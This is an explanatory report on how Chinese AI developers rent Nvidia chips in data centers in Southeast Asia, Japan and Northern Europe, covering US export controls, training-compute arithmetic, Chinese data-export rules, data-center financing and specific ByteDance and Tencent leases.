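# Chinese AI Developers' Use of Offshore Data Centers and Rented Foreign Computing Power

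## What does it mean for a Chinese developer to train on chips abroad?

Since October 2022, exporters have needed a US license to send the most powerful AI chips to China. Chinese companies that develop AI models still want those chips, most of which come from the American designer Nvidia, and some rent them in data centers abroad instead of importing them. Engineers in Hangzhou or Beijing log in remotely to machines in Malaysia or Singapore, run their programs there, and copy the results home. Two people with direct knowledge told the Financial Times in 2025 that the e-commerce group Alibaba and TikTok's parent ByteDance were among the companies training their newest models in Southeast Asia. The Irish Times also published the report, under the title *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*.

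US rules did not generally forbid Chinese developers from training on chips abroad until 19 November 2026, when *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. The rule was issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls. Remote access means using chips over a network without possessing them. The rule requires an exporter to get a license for advanced chips if it knows they are going to a data center that will give a Chinese company a significant volume of computing power.

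### Training a model and running one

The AI model behind a chatbot is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, plus a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training sets the parameters. The developer feeds the model a batch of text, measures how badly it predicts each next word, and slightly adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. It repeats this with new batches for weeks or months. The result is a file of parameters, which the developer can copy to any country while the chips stay where they are.

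The difficulty lies in the amount of arithmetic. Developers count it in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and they estimate the size of a run like this:

**FLOP = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilization × seconds**

Utilization is the share of their peak speed that the chips deliver. They fall short of that peak because they spend part of the time waiting for data, for one another or for repairs. Nvidia advertises a peak of 1,979 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers for its H100 chip, but that figure includes the speedup from a shortcut that skips zeros in the data. Without the shortcut, the H100 reaches about 989 trillion, which engineers call its dense speed.

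A developer that runs 10,000 H100s at 40% utilization for 60 days, or about 5.2 million seconds, uses roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A single H100 working at the same rate would need more than 1,600 years. With 10,000 of Nvidia's later GB200 chips, whose dense 16-bit speed is 2,500 trillion operations per second, the same job would take about 24 days.

All of these chips work on one model. Each handles part of the batch or part of the model, and they have to exchange results before the next adjustment, so slow links leave expensive hardware idle. This is why Nvidia sells the GB200 in racks that join 72 chips through very fast connections, with further networking between the racks. When Nvidia compared training speeds for a model with 1.8 trillion parameters, it assumed a cluster of 32,768 chips. Ten thousand chips spread across many data centers, with a few hundred at each site, would be much worse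 for training one model than ten thousand in one hall.

Inference means running a finished model to answer users' requests. Each request needs only a small group of chips, so a company can spread inference over many sites and put them near its customers. The work continues for as long as people use the product. Processing speed usually limits training, while memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data, more often limits inference, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The later stages of training often involve inference too, because developers have the model write many answers and reward the good ones.

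The Irish Times reported that most Chinese companies prefer Nvidia's advanced chips for training but increasingly use Chinese-made chips for inference. They also use Southeast Asian data centers to serve customers outside China, so a Chinese company's lease on a data center in Malaysia doesn't prove that it trains models there.

Chips differ in speed, so a bare count of them can mislead. Analysts often convert a mixed fleet into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power. *AI Chip Users* (2026), by Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI computing, divides each chip's peak dense speed on 8-bit numbers by that of the H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. If a chip cannot handle 8-bit numbers, the paper uses its 16-bit speed instead. A GB200-generation chip counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents.

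Colossus, the American developer xAI's data center, illustrates the conversion. By IFP's count, it held 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 GB200 chips in June 2025. These 230,000 chips amount to about 276,000 H100-equivalents. Each H200 counts as one H100 because the two have the same processor, but this ignores the H200's larger and faster memory, which makes it the better chip for inference.

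### Who is who in a data center

A training run in a rented data center can involve up to five parties, which are easy to confuse. The building owner supplies floor space, power and cooling. The chip owner has paid for the servers. The cloud operator keeps the machines working and gives customers accounts. The tenant signs the contract for computing capacity, and the developer writes the training code and keeps the finished model.

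Training abroad can involve five companies in five places. In a hypothetical case, a Malaysian property firm owns the data hall, a Singaporean investor owns the servers inside it, and a Japanese cloud company operates them. The tenant is a subsidiary with an address in Dubai, and the developer that owns the subsidiary has its offices in Beijing. One company can also fill several of these roles, as Google does when it runs its own models on its own chips.

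Leading American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic also rent most of the chips they use, as of 2026, from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI. Companies that own chips do not always use them for their own AI work. Google rents out or assigns elsewhere much of its computing power, so its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, cannot use that part. Counting the chips that Chinese companies own would therefore leave out those they rent, and a count of the chips in Malaysia would not show who uses them.

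The law also treats these parties differently. If a data center abroad begins to supply significant computing power to a Chinese company after the chips have arrived, the 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security requires the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer to get a license. The customer's status depends on where it or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters, so the tenant's Dubai address in the invented case would not change the answer.

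### The routes to a foreign chip

In the arrangement that people in the business describe most often, a Chinese developer rents chips from a third-country operator, neither American nor Chinese. The Irish Times reported that Chinese companies typically lease data centers that non-Chinese firms own and operate. The developer uses the chips without owning them.

A Chinese developer can instead use chips owned by its overseas subsidiary. This makes it less dependent on an outside data center operator, but US rules treat buying chips quite differently from renting them. Since November 2023, an exporter has needed a license to sell advanced chips to any company with a Chinese parent, even one that takes delivery outside China. BIS restated this in guidance of 31 May 2026, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Quartz (2026) reported that the guidance concerned whether Chinese AI companies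 with operations in countries such as Malaysia had been able to acquire high-end processors. The two routes differ in who owns the chips, which can be hard to tell from outside because a subsidiary in Singapore may be renting from someone else's data center.

The remaining route is to rent from an American cloud company, whose data centers may be in the United States or elsewhere. The early chip controls did not prohibit this. *Semiconductors and Artificial Intelligence*, from the US Congressional Research Service, noted that no controls stopped Chinese AI firms from training models through cloud providers inside or outside China.

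On all three routes the chip stays outside China, and only data, code and the finished model cross the border. If the contract ends or the operator cuts the connection, the tenant loses the computing power but keeps the model. Diversion, commonly called smuggling, means unlawfully moving controlled chips to a buyer or country for which no license exists. Typically the chip itself enters China, where the user can keep it for as long as it works and no foreign operator can cut off access. (A subsidiary that bought chips abroad without the necessary license would also break US rules, even if the chips never entered China.) Some organizations seem to have both rented and smuggled chips. *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*, a commentary on the 2023 controls from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), cited findings that blacklisted Chinese entities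 had done so, renting restricted chips through the cloud.

### What the controls of 2022 and 2023 restrict

The first controls, of 7 October 2022, required a license to export chips to China if they had both high processing performance and fast links to other chips, as Nvidia's A100 and H100 did. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for the Chinese market whose links were slow enough to stay under the limit of 600 gigabytes per second (CSIS, *Where the Chips Fall*). In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) closed that gap by dropping the link-speed test and judging chips on processing performance alone. The same rule extended the license requirement to further groups of countries and to companies with Chinese parents, wherever they operate. Applications to export the chips to China itself faced a presumption of denial.

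The main yardstick in the 2023 rule is total processing performance, or TPP. It equals a chip's dense operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The official formula reads 2 × MacTOPS × bit length. A MacTOPS is a trillion multiply-and-add steps per second, and the 2 is there because each step counts as two operations. Data sheets already count them that way, so the published speed can go straight in:

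- H100: 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800
- GB200 generation: 2,500 × 16 = 40,000

For the second figure, Nvidia gives a speed of 360,000 trillion operations per second for a whole rack, again with the shortcut for zeros. Dividing that by 72 chips, then halving it to remove the effect of the shortcut, gives 2,500 trillion per chip. SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications*, a table from a chip research firm, lists the same dense speed. Using 8-bit numbers doesn't change the result for either chip, because the speed doubles when the bit length halves and the product of the two stays the same.

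A TPP of 4,800 is enough on its own to bring a data center chip under the strictest part of the control. The H100's TPP is more than three times that threshold, and the GB200 chip's is more than eight times. Chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 also fall under it if they deliver that performance from a small enough area of silicon.

Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to fit beneath the new limits. It was a weak substitute, since IFP rates the H200 as almost six times as powerful. Non-Chinese companies in Malaysia or Singapore could still buy the better chips without a license. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that those two countries, along with Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, came under a license requirement only with the November 2026 rule. The best hardware a Chinese developer could lawfully use was therefore often in another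 company's data center in a nearby country.

The H20 also became hard to get after 9 April 2025, when the US government told Nvidia that it would need a license to export the chip to China. Nvidia (2025) took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments. Offshore training rose steadily after that, according to unnamed people in the trade who spoke to the Financial Times, though they did not say by how much. One of them, a data center operator in Singapore, called the move abroad "an obvious choice", as The Irish Times reported. These accounts fit the timing of the April restriction, but it can only have been one of several causes, since the H100 and its successors had been off limits in China well before it.

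Washington has since loosened some of these limits. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) records that it approved H20 sales again in August 2025 in return for 15% of the proceeds, though Chinese regulators then moved to keep the chip out. Since 15 January 2026, BIS has reviewed applications to sell H200-class chips to China case by case instead of presuming denial, a change that the law firm Pillsbury links to a 25% fee for the US government. These changes did not cover Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200. In November 2025, the administration had decided against exporting even a special version of Blackwell to China.

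## How is a training run abroad arranged and carried out?

To train a model abroad, a Chinese developer needs servers in a building with enough power and cooling, a company that can sign the contract, and a way to get its data there. Industry experts told Asia Times that Chinese companies in Southeast Asia either buy computing power on someone else's machines or install their own server cabinets in a data center.

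A developer that buys computing power pays to use servers that are already running. A company that installs its own cabinets leases space with electricity and cooling, often for ten years or more, and has to obtain the servers itself. A long lease can make sense for a group like ByteDance, which runs several online services in many countries, but a smaller developer with one model to train would have little use for it.

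### Finding the servers

Some investors find customers before they buy servers. In January 2025 Adam Ooi, a director at a Malaysian family office, put $5 million into a fund that buys AI servers and leases them out. *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, 2025), a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the fund's manager found customers in China, Singapore and Indonesia, then bought hundreds of Nvidia servers for a data center in Malaysia. Because the Chinese customer doesn't have to order any chips, it avoids the US license requirement on sales to Chinese-owned companies abroad.

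A developer can also take over a lease intended for another customer. Early in 2025, a Beijing technology company took over the lease on 200 AI servers in Malaysia that the data center had set aside for an American cloud company, people who knew of the arrangement told Huang and Lin.

Large tenants may already know an operator from doing business in China. DayOne, a Singapore company that builds data centers across Southeast Asia, began as the international business of GDS, a large Chinese data center operator. GDS won an order from ByteDance in 2020 and expanded into Southeast Asia the following year, when ByteDance's TikTok was growing quickly there. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 recounts this history in *字节的算力供应商，要IPO了* (2026), relying partly on reporting by The Information. DayOne became a separate group in January 2025, and GDS's stake has since fallen to about 19%.

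### Sixty hard drives to Malaysia

Huang and Lin also followed one offshore run from the contract to the finished model. They did not name the Chinese developer, and they based their account on people involved in the work and a corporate registry document.

The developer first used the Malaysian data center in July 2024, through a subsidiary in Singapore. Late that year, Nvidia and the companies that sell its servers began checking the end users of its chips more strictly. The data center then asked the developer to work through a Malaysian company instead, which both sides thought might attract less scrutiny. The developer registered one in Kuala Lumpur, with three Malaysian citizens as directors and an offshore holding company as its parent.

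Huang and Lin attribute the data center's request for the change to the stricter checks by Nvidia and its vendors. Singapore was also becoming a riskier place to do such business. In February 2025, after the request, its authorities accused three people of lying about the final destination of Nvidia servers worth millions of dollars.

Back in China, the engineers spent more than eight weeks refining the data and adjusting the training program, because big changes would be hard to make once the data had left the country. In early March 2025 four of them flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The 60 drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video clips. On a trip the year before, the engineers had carried all the drives in one piece of luggage. This time they split them up to avoid suspicion at Malaysian customs.

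Tom's Hardware gave the total as 4.8 petabytes, sixty times the Journal's figure, because it read 80 terabytes as the amount on each drive instead of the total. The Journal's figure works out to about 1.3 terabytes per drive, an ordinary size.

The engineers flew the drives in because they had decided it would be the fastest way. Sending so much data over the internet, they thought, could take months. The arithmetic supports them only if the connection was slow. Eighty terabytes is 640 trillion bits:

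- at 100 megabits per second, the transfer takes about 74 days
- at 1 gigabit per second, it takes a little over 7 days

A transfer lasting months therefore implies a sustained speed of roughly 100 megabits per second or less, slower than many home connections. Connections across China's border may well have been that slow for this company. A larger company with a dedicated international line could have sent the same data in about a week instead of carrying it in suitcases.

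At the data center, the engineers loaded the data onto about 300 rented servers with advanced Nvidia chips. Huang and Lin don't give the chip model or the rent. Nvidia's standard training servers hold eight chips each, so 300 of them would contain about 2,400. If these were H100s working at 40% utilization, they would perform about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 30 days. The engineers were back in China by the time the article appeared in mid-June, so the run lasted three months at most. Even three months would give only about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a little over a third of what 10,000 H100s can do in 60 days.

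The engineers returned with several hundred gigabytes of data, including the model's parameters. If each parameter takes up two bytes, a common format, a model with 200 billion parameters fills 400 gigabytes. Even at 100 megabits per second, sending a file of that size to China would take about nine hours, so bringing the model home is easier than the other steps.

AFP's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (19 June 2025) reported that the Malaysian government was looking into the case. Huang and Lin wrote that it was hard to tell whether anyone had broken US rules, because several layers of intermediaries usually stand between the Chinese user and the American chip company.

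### Running the job from a distance

Once the data and the program are in place, the engineers can do most of the remaining work from China by remote login. *美, 중국의 해외 AI 반도체 사용 막는다…동남아 AIDC '대출 리스크' 부상* (황, 2026), an article on the Korean news site iNews24, describes this as the usual arrangement. Remote login needs little bandwidth because the engineers send short commands and receive progress figures. They can stop the run, change a setting and restart it from the last saved copy of the parameters. Replacing a large part of the training data is much harder, which is probably why the developer in the Journal's account spent two months on preparation.

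A customer that rents working servers can leave repairs to the operator. In DayOne's data centers, however, customers install and run their own servers, while DayOne maintains the building and guarantees its power and cooling, according to 智东西. A Chinese tenant in such a building therefore needs technicians on site, either its own employees or another company's.

### What Chinese law lets out of the country

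Gary Wojtaszek, a director of both GDS and DayOne, told Asia Times that "you can't import chips, but you can export your data to train your model." He has a commercial interest in that being true, and Chinese law attaches conditions to exporting data.

The main rules date from 22 March 2024, when the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued new provisions on sending data abroad. Hao (2024), in *Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-border Data Flows*, gives the English text. The provisions are mainly concerned with two kinds of data. One is personal information, with a stricter standard for sensitive kinds such as medical records. The other is "important data", which could directly endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health if someone leaked or misused it. For most companies the requirements depend on how many people's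 information they have sent abroad since 1 January of the current year:

| What the company sends abroad | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Neither personal information nor important data | No approval |
| Non-sensitive information on up to 100,000 people | No approval |
| Non-sensitive information on 100,000 to 1 million people, or sensitive information on fewer than 10,000 | A standard contract with the recipient, or certification |
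| Non-sensitive information on 1 million people or more, sensitive information on 10,000 or more, or any important data | A security assessment by the regulator |

Operators of critical infrastructure generally need the assessment for any personal information they send abroad. A company that uses a contract must file it with the regulator's provincial branch, while an accredited agency handles certification, according to Morrison Foerster's *China's New CBDT Regime*. The provisions do not distinguish between data sent over a network and data carried on a hard drive in a suitcase. The Journal's article does not mention whether the developer sought clearance in China for its 80 terabytes.

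Some companies do pass the security assessment. Geopolitechs' *China Further Clarify Its Outbound Data flow Policy* translates official answers from April 2025, in which the regulator reported completing 298 assessments by that March. Of these, 44 involved important data, and the regulator refused 7 of the 44. It cleared 325 of the 509 items of important data that companies had asked to send abroad. These figures probably make the process look easier than it is, since companies that expect a refusal may never apply.

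It is less clear how the rules apply to text that developers collect from the web. A large set of Chinese web pages very likely includes information on more than a million people, so on a literal reading a developer would need an assessment before sending it abroad. Geopolitechs (2024) judged that strict and unclear data export rules were holding back Chinese companies that wanted to train abroad. Local officials in Beijing had just relaxed those rules for some companies. In August 2024 the city's free trade zone issued a list that raised the thresholds for companies there that export sensitive audio, images or text, but not video, to train AI models.

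Data collected abroad faces fewer restrictions. The 2024 provisions let a company bring foreign personal information into China for processing and then send it out again without approval, as long as it adds no Chinese personal information or important data. A developer can therefore have foreign material cleaned and labeled in China before training on it elsewhere. If it collects web pages outside China and stores them at the offshore site, they don't have to enter China.

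Industry insiders told the Financial Times, in the report that The Irish Times republished, that Chinese technology groups may not move private data out of the country, so any training that adapts a model to a Chinese client's own data has to stay in China. The written rules are less strict, because a company can apply for an assessment. But a bank or a hospital has little reason to go through one so that its supplier can use faster chips, so the insiders may be accurately describing what companies do in practice.

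Some industries face further obstacles. Access to Chinese health data remains tightly managed and varies by case, according to the Atlantic Council (2026). The Chinese government has also issued guidelines on which vehicle data carmakers must submit for review before exporting it, Huld explains in *China's New Vehicle Data Export Guidelines*. Even when data needs no approval under the 2024 provisions, exporting it must still comply with China's laws on state secrets and export control, Geopolitechs notes.

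A developer can get around much of this by dividing the work. It trains a general model abroad on public and foreign data, copies the parameters to China, and adapts the model there to each client's private data. Adapting a model usually takes far less computing power than training it, so the developer can do it on the weaker chips available at home.

### Borrowing against the lease

Data center buildings have to be financed long before the first server arrives. Large technology companies built 48% of the operating data center capacity in the United States for their own use, but only 16% in Southeast Asia, according to *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026). Most of the remaining Southeast Asian capacity belongs to operators that rent out space and rely mainly on bank loans. Since 2023, these operators have raised $48 billion in syndicated loans, in which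 several banks share the lending. Southeast Asian banks account for 31% of the total, European banks for 19% and Chinese banks for 12%.

Data center developers sign long leases with large customers and use the expected rent to raise money for construction, as 황 explains. Banks will lend for an unfinished building if a reliable tenant has already promised to pay for it. DayOne leases capacity by the megawatt, usually for 10 to 15 years, on "take-or-pay" terms, which oblige the customer to pay for the agreed capacity whether or not it uses it. The customer generally pays for electricity separately, so DayOne doesn't bear the risk of higher power prices. DayOne needs 8.5 to 12 months to deliver a data center, according to 智东西.

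DayOne's accounts became public when it filed for a US stock market listing on 5 October 2026 (Reuters, *DayOne Data Centers files for US IPO*, 2026). Its revenue for the first half of 2026 was $512 million, more than in the whole of 2025. A single customer provided 69.2% of that, according to 郑 (2026) in *字节撑起近七成生意，数据中心DayOne 赴美上市遇冷？*, published by the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. The prospectus does not name the customer but describes it as a technology company with a leading global short-video platform. The Information identified it as ByteDance, and Reuters also presumed that it was. The American company Oracle provided about another 15%.

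智东西, again citing The Information, reports that ByteDance had committed by September 2026 to rent 838 megawatts from DayOne in Malaysia, Thailand and Finland. The stated purposes were video services and processing online sales. DayOne's figures therefore show how the buildings are financed, but not how much AI training happens in them.

Rent covers only a small part of what DayOne spends on growth. In the first half of 2026, it spent $3.11 billion on land, buildings and equipment, about six times its revenue, while its operations brought in $14 million in cash after expenses. Investors and lenders supplied the difference. DayOne's borrowings stood at $4.43 billion at the end of June, according to 郑. DayOne says a single financing for its Malaysian sites in 2025 provided 15 billion ringgit ($3.6 billion), and it arranged another of the same size in October 2026. That month it was also considering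 cutting its planned share sale from as much as $5 billion to between $2.5 billion and $3 billion, or postponing it.

Tenants also borrow. Garcia Herrero writes that 15 Chinese banks pledged $18.9 billion to a syndicated loan for ByteDance, reportedly to finance data centers in Southeast Asia. That was 64% of the total, which implies a loan of nearly $30 billion.

황 warns that an operator could struggle to cover its running costs and interest payments if a tenant like ByteDance reduced or ended its leases. Take-or-pay terms offer some protection, but only while the contract is in force and the tenant keeps paying. Since the US rule of November 2026 took effect, lenders have increasingly demanded proof of a US export license before releasing money for chips, according to The News International's *US chip curbs trigger bank scrutiny of Asia AI data centres* (2026).

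## Which Chinese companies use clusters in which countries?

ByteDance and Tencent, the group behind the messaging app WeChat, are the tenants in most of the large offshore clusters that press reports and company documents describe in detail. Some of these clusters were already at work when the reports appeared, while others were still plans. The cases with a published number of chips are:

| Tenant | Operator and location | Chips | Stage |
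|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Aolani Cloud, Malaysia | About 36,000 B200 | Plan in March 2026, probably incomplete that September |
| ByteDance | Nscale, Norway | 2,304 B200 | Running |
| ByteDance | Operator not named, Indonesia | More than 7,000 B200 | Talks, before March 2026 |
| Tencent | Oracle, several sites in Southeast Asia | About 100,000, model not disclosed | Five-year lease from 2026 |
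| Tencent | Nscale, Indonesia | About 6,000 GB300 | Plan in December 2026 |
| Tencent | Datasection, a Japanese company | Most of about 15,000 Blackwell chips | Contracts by December 2025 |
| INF Tech | Indosat, Indonesia | About 2,300 GB200 | Purchase by November 2025 |

The B200 and GB200 are Nvidia Blackwell chips, and the GB300 is a later, faster version that Nvidia calls Blackwell Ultra. Most of the numbers come from unnamed people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal or the Financial Times. The Norwegian cluster is better documented because a loan agreement lists the chip model, the number of chips and the site.

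### ByteDance in Malaysia

ByteDance's largest known project in Malaysia is with Aolani Cloud, a Singapore company that buys Nvidia servers and rents them out. The Wall Street Journal reported the plan on 12 March 2026, citing people familiar with it. According to Tanna and Christy's Reuters summary of the article, the companies were working to install about 500 Blackwell systems in Malaysia with roughly 36,000 B200 chips. The hardware would probably cost more than $2.5 billion. The systems are presumably Nvidia's 72-chip racks, since these figures work out to 72 chips and about $5 million per system.

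At 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, the full cluster would supply as much computing power as about 90,000 H100s. It would have 15 times as many chips as the 300 servers that the developer with the suitcases of hard drives probably used.

Aolani was running only about $100 million worth of hardware at the time, one twenty-fifth of what the plan called for. According to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*, investors including the Singapore venture capital firm K3 Ventures set up the company in late 2023, with a holding company in the Cayman Islands. Aolani had been leasing H100 servers in Malaysia to ByteDance since February 2025.

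The Journal's sources said ByteDance wanted the new chips for AI research and development outside China and to meet global customer demand. Those uses cover both training and inference, but nobody has reported how ByteDance would divide the chips between them. According to The Decoder, the company earns about a quarter of its revenue outside China, runs more than a dozen AI apps and has sizable AI teams in Singapore, San Jose and Seattle. Some of the engineers using the Malaysian chips may therefore work in Singapore or California instead of Beijing.

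ByteDance also had some prospect of getting chips in China. The Decoder reports that China approved imports of more than 400,000 H200s for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent in January 2026. But the H200 is a generation older than the B200.

Nvidia and Aolani both defended the arrangement. An Nvidia spokesperson told Reuters that the export rules allow clouds outside controlled countries "by design", and that Nvidia reviews every cloud partner before approving it. Aolani said that it followed all the export rules and that its customers neither own the chips nor have any claim over them. Ownership mattered because the US required a license for chip sales to Chinese-owned companies abroad.

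In September 2026, Aolani (2026) said that it expected to deploy 22,000 Blackwell Ultra chips in Malaysia and the Philippines in early 2027, bringing its total to more than 48,000. This implies that it had already deployed or committed to about 26,000 chips for all its customers together. If the announcement counts all of Aolani's chips, the 36,000-chip ByteDance cluster could not have been complete by September.

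Some of the chips due in 2027 may also be for ByteDance. YCO Cloud (2026), Aolani's partner in the Philippines, announced that more than 10,000 Blackwell Ultra chips would go to the Philippines in the first quarter. If these are part of the 22,000, up to 12,000 remain for Malaysia, and Aolani would have about 38,000 chips outside the Philippines. That is close to the size of the cluster in the Journal's report, though this could be a coincidence. Neither announcement names ByteDance, and Aolani told Reuters that it aims to serve multiple companies across Asia and globally.

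The electricity figures also fit a cluster of roughly this size. A 72-chip Blackwell rack draws about 130 kilowatts, so 500 of them need about 65 megawatts before cooling. Aolani committed to about 80 megawatts in Malaysia in 2026, according to Xinhua's *Singapore firm plans for up to 500MW AI data center capacity* (2026). It has also signed letters of intent for another 500 megawatts there, to start operating in the second half of 2027. Letters of intent are usually not binding, so this expansion is much less certain than the 80 megawatts.

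It became even less certain in November 2026, when Malaysia came under a US license requirement for advanced chips. Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026) cites a senior industry insider as saying that Nvidia was temporarily suspending server shipments to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. The Philippines is not among those countries, so Aolani may be able to fill its site there first.

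Malaysia introduced its own permit requirement in July 2025, after Washington pressed it to monitor shipments of Nvidia's best chips. According to The Decoder, the requirement was meant to stop people from moving the chips on to other countries. A tenant like ByteDance can use the chips remotely while they stay in Malaysia, so it has no need to move them.

### Indonesia and Japan

The Indonesian cases involve both large Chinese groups and a much smaller company. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecom operator, had bought 32 GB200 racks with some 2,300 chips from Aivres for about $100 million. Aivres is an American server maker partly owned by Inspur, a blacklisted Chinese group. The customer for the computing power was INF Tech, a Shanghai startup that wanted to train models for finance and scientific research.

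This case shows that a startup can rent the same chips as ByteDance if a local company will buy them. It involves more parties than most: an American chip designer, a partly Chinese-owned server maker, an Indonesian owner and a Chinese user. Indosat needed no US license at the time because it was a non-Chinese buyer in Indonesia.

ByteDance was also negotiating for access to an Indonesian cluster of over 7,000 B200s, the Journal reported before March 2026, according to The Decoder. These talks are weak evidence of a deal, since companies often negotiate with several operators and sign with one.

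Tencent's Indonesian project is further along. The company plans to lease about 6,000 GB300 chips at a site run by Nscale, a British cloud company backed by Nvidia, according to EconoTimes' *Nscale Signs About $3 Billion in Compute-Leasing Agreements* (2026). The deal is one of several between Nscale and Chinese technology companies, together worth about $3 billion. AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026) traces that figure to unnamed sources cited by the Financial Times. The agreements are at different stages, so Nscale has not yet earned the $3 billion. Since November 2026, the Indonesian project has needed US approval both to ship the chips and to serve Tencent.

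The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that Tencent had used an intermediary to secure access to most of about 15,000 Blackwell chips belonging to Datasection, a former marketing data company that had moved into AI data centers. The contracts were worth more than $1.2 billion, and one of the clusters was in Osaka, Japan. Because of the intermediary, Tencent might not have appeared on Datasection's customer list.

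Japan is not among the five countries that came under the license requirement in November 2026. Operators there can still buy Blackwell chips fairly easily, but they too now need a license to serve a Chinese customer as large as Tencent.

### Tencent's lease from Oracle

The largest lease in these reports is Tencent's five-year lease, signed in 2026, of about 100,000 advanced chips in several of Oracle's Southeast Asian data centers. The deal is worth about $7 billion, with roughly 30% payable upfront, and is Tencent's largest overseas lease from a US cloud provider. These details come from *Tencent leases 100,000 Oracle AI chips abroad in a $7bn deal* (Dina, 2026), which summarizes a Financial Times article based on people familiar with the matter.

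Tencent executives said they would use the company's new computing power first to train bigger versions of Hunyuan, its family of AI models, and then to run them. Tencent's cloud division could later rent out some of the capacity. Most of the other cases lack such a clear statement of purpose.

It is less clear which chips Tencent is leasing from Oracle. Downing (2026), in *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion*, notes that neither company has said. Spread over five years, $7 billion for 100,000 chips comes to about $1.60 per chip per hour, which Downing puts at 43% below the standard rate for an H100. That price would be remarkably low for a newer, faster chip.

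Many of the chips Oracle is leasing to Tencent are probably older than Blackwell, unless the reported $7 billion leaves out part of what Tencent will pay. Indosat reportedly paid about $43,000 per Blackwell chip, including the rest of the rack, and the Aolani plan implies about $69,000. At those prices, 100,000 Blackwell chips would cost Oracle between $4.3 billion and $6.9 billion before buildings, power and staff, leaving little or no profit on a $7 billion lease.

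If the chips Tencent leases were all H100s, they would supply 100,000 H100-equivalents, only slightly more than ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia would supply with about a third as many chips. Tencent's chips are also spread across several data centers, which makes it harder to use all of them for one training run.

The upfront payment comes to about $2.1 billion, a large sum even for Tencent. The company's cash flow was negative by 13.8 billion yuan ($2.06 billion) in the second quarter of 2026, reportedly for the first time in more than a decade. Its chief financial officer, John Lo, blamed heavy spending on AI infrastructure and prepayments for computing power. The negative cash flow was close in size to the upfront payment, though Tencent may have paid Oracle in a different quarter.

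### Norway and Iceland

ByteDance rents chips from Nscale in northern Europe. In a prospectus for a New York share listing, filed on 18 September 2026, Nscale warned investors that a few customers provided much of its revenue, but it did not name the largest. The Financial Times identified that customer as Spring (SG) Pte. Ltd., a ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore that accounted for nearly three-quarters of Nscale's sales in 2025.

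*ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO* (Dina, 2026) describes a $105 million loan agreement filed as a supporting document to Nscale's draft registration. The loan pays for 2,304 B200 chips at Nscale's data center in Glomfjord, Norway, and the agreement names a cloud services contract between Spring and an Nscale company. The Australian bank Macquarie acts as agent for the lenders. The parties signed the loan agreement in June 2025 and revised it that September.

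Neither the loan agreement nor the prospectus mentions ByteDance, so that link depends on the Financial Times's reporting. The rest comes from Nscale's filings with the US securities regulator, which companies have strong legal reasons to get right. The cluster was clearly in use, because it was earning money. Dina notes that Tom's Hardware attributed $24 million of Nscale's $33 million in 2025 revenue to Spring.

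Nscale's revenue then grew quickly, reaching $140.6 million in the first half of 2026. Its largest customer provided 52% of that, or about $73 million. The prospectus does not name this customer either. If it was still Spring, ByteDance spent three times as much with Nscale in those six months as in all of 2025.

EconoTimes reports that ByteDance's leases with Nscale now also cover capacity in Iceland. It is unclear what the chips are for. TikTok has many users in Europe, so ByteDance could be using the chips in Norway to run recommendation systems or chatbots for those users rather than to train new models.

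The new US rule already applies to the Norwegian and Icelandic leases. *Nscale Must Ask Washington for a Licence to Keep Renting Nvidia GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Nscale will have to apply for a license to keep serving ByteDance at both locations.

### Thailand, Brazil and other large projects

TikTok's projects in Thailand and Brazil are much more expensive than the Aolani cluster, but there is less evidence that they are for AI training. In 2026 Thailand approved a TikTok project worth 842 billion baht ($24.8 billion) to add servers there, according to Yicai Global. That is about ten times the reported cost of the chips ByteDance wanted from Aolani. Yicai gives no number of AI chips, and TikTok needs many ordinary servers to store videos, recommend them to users and process online sales.

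The approved sum also doesn't show what was running in 2026, because TikTok will presumably spend it over several years. Chen Jingwei, a data center expert, told Yicai that Chinese internet companies build in Southeast Asia to meet demand from local e-commerce and to get around the US ban on advanced chips. Both reasons may apply to TikTok in Thailand, but the size of the budget doesn't show how much each matters.

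Alibaba, Tencent and the telecom equipment maker Huawei have also opened AI cloud zones in Thailand. A cloud zone is a group of data centers from which a provider sells computing power to customers, such as a bank that wants to run a chatbot. The provider could also train its own models on the same machines, but opening a zone does not mean that it does.

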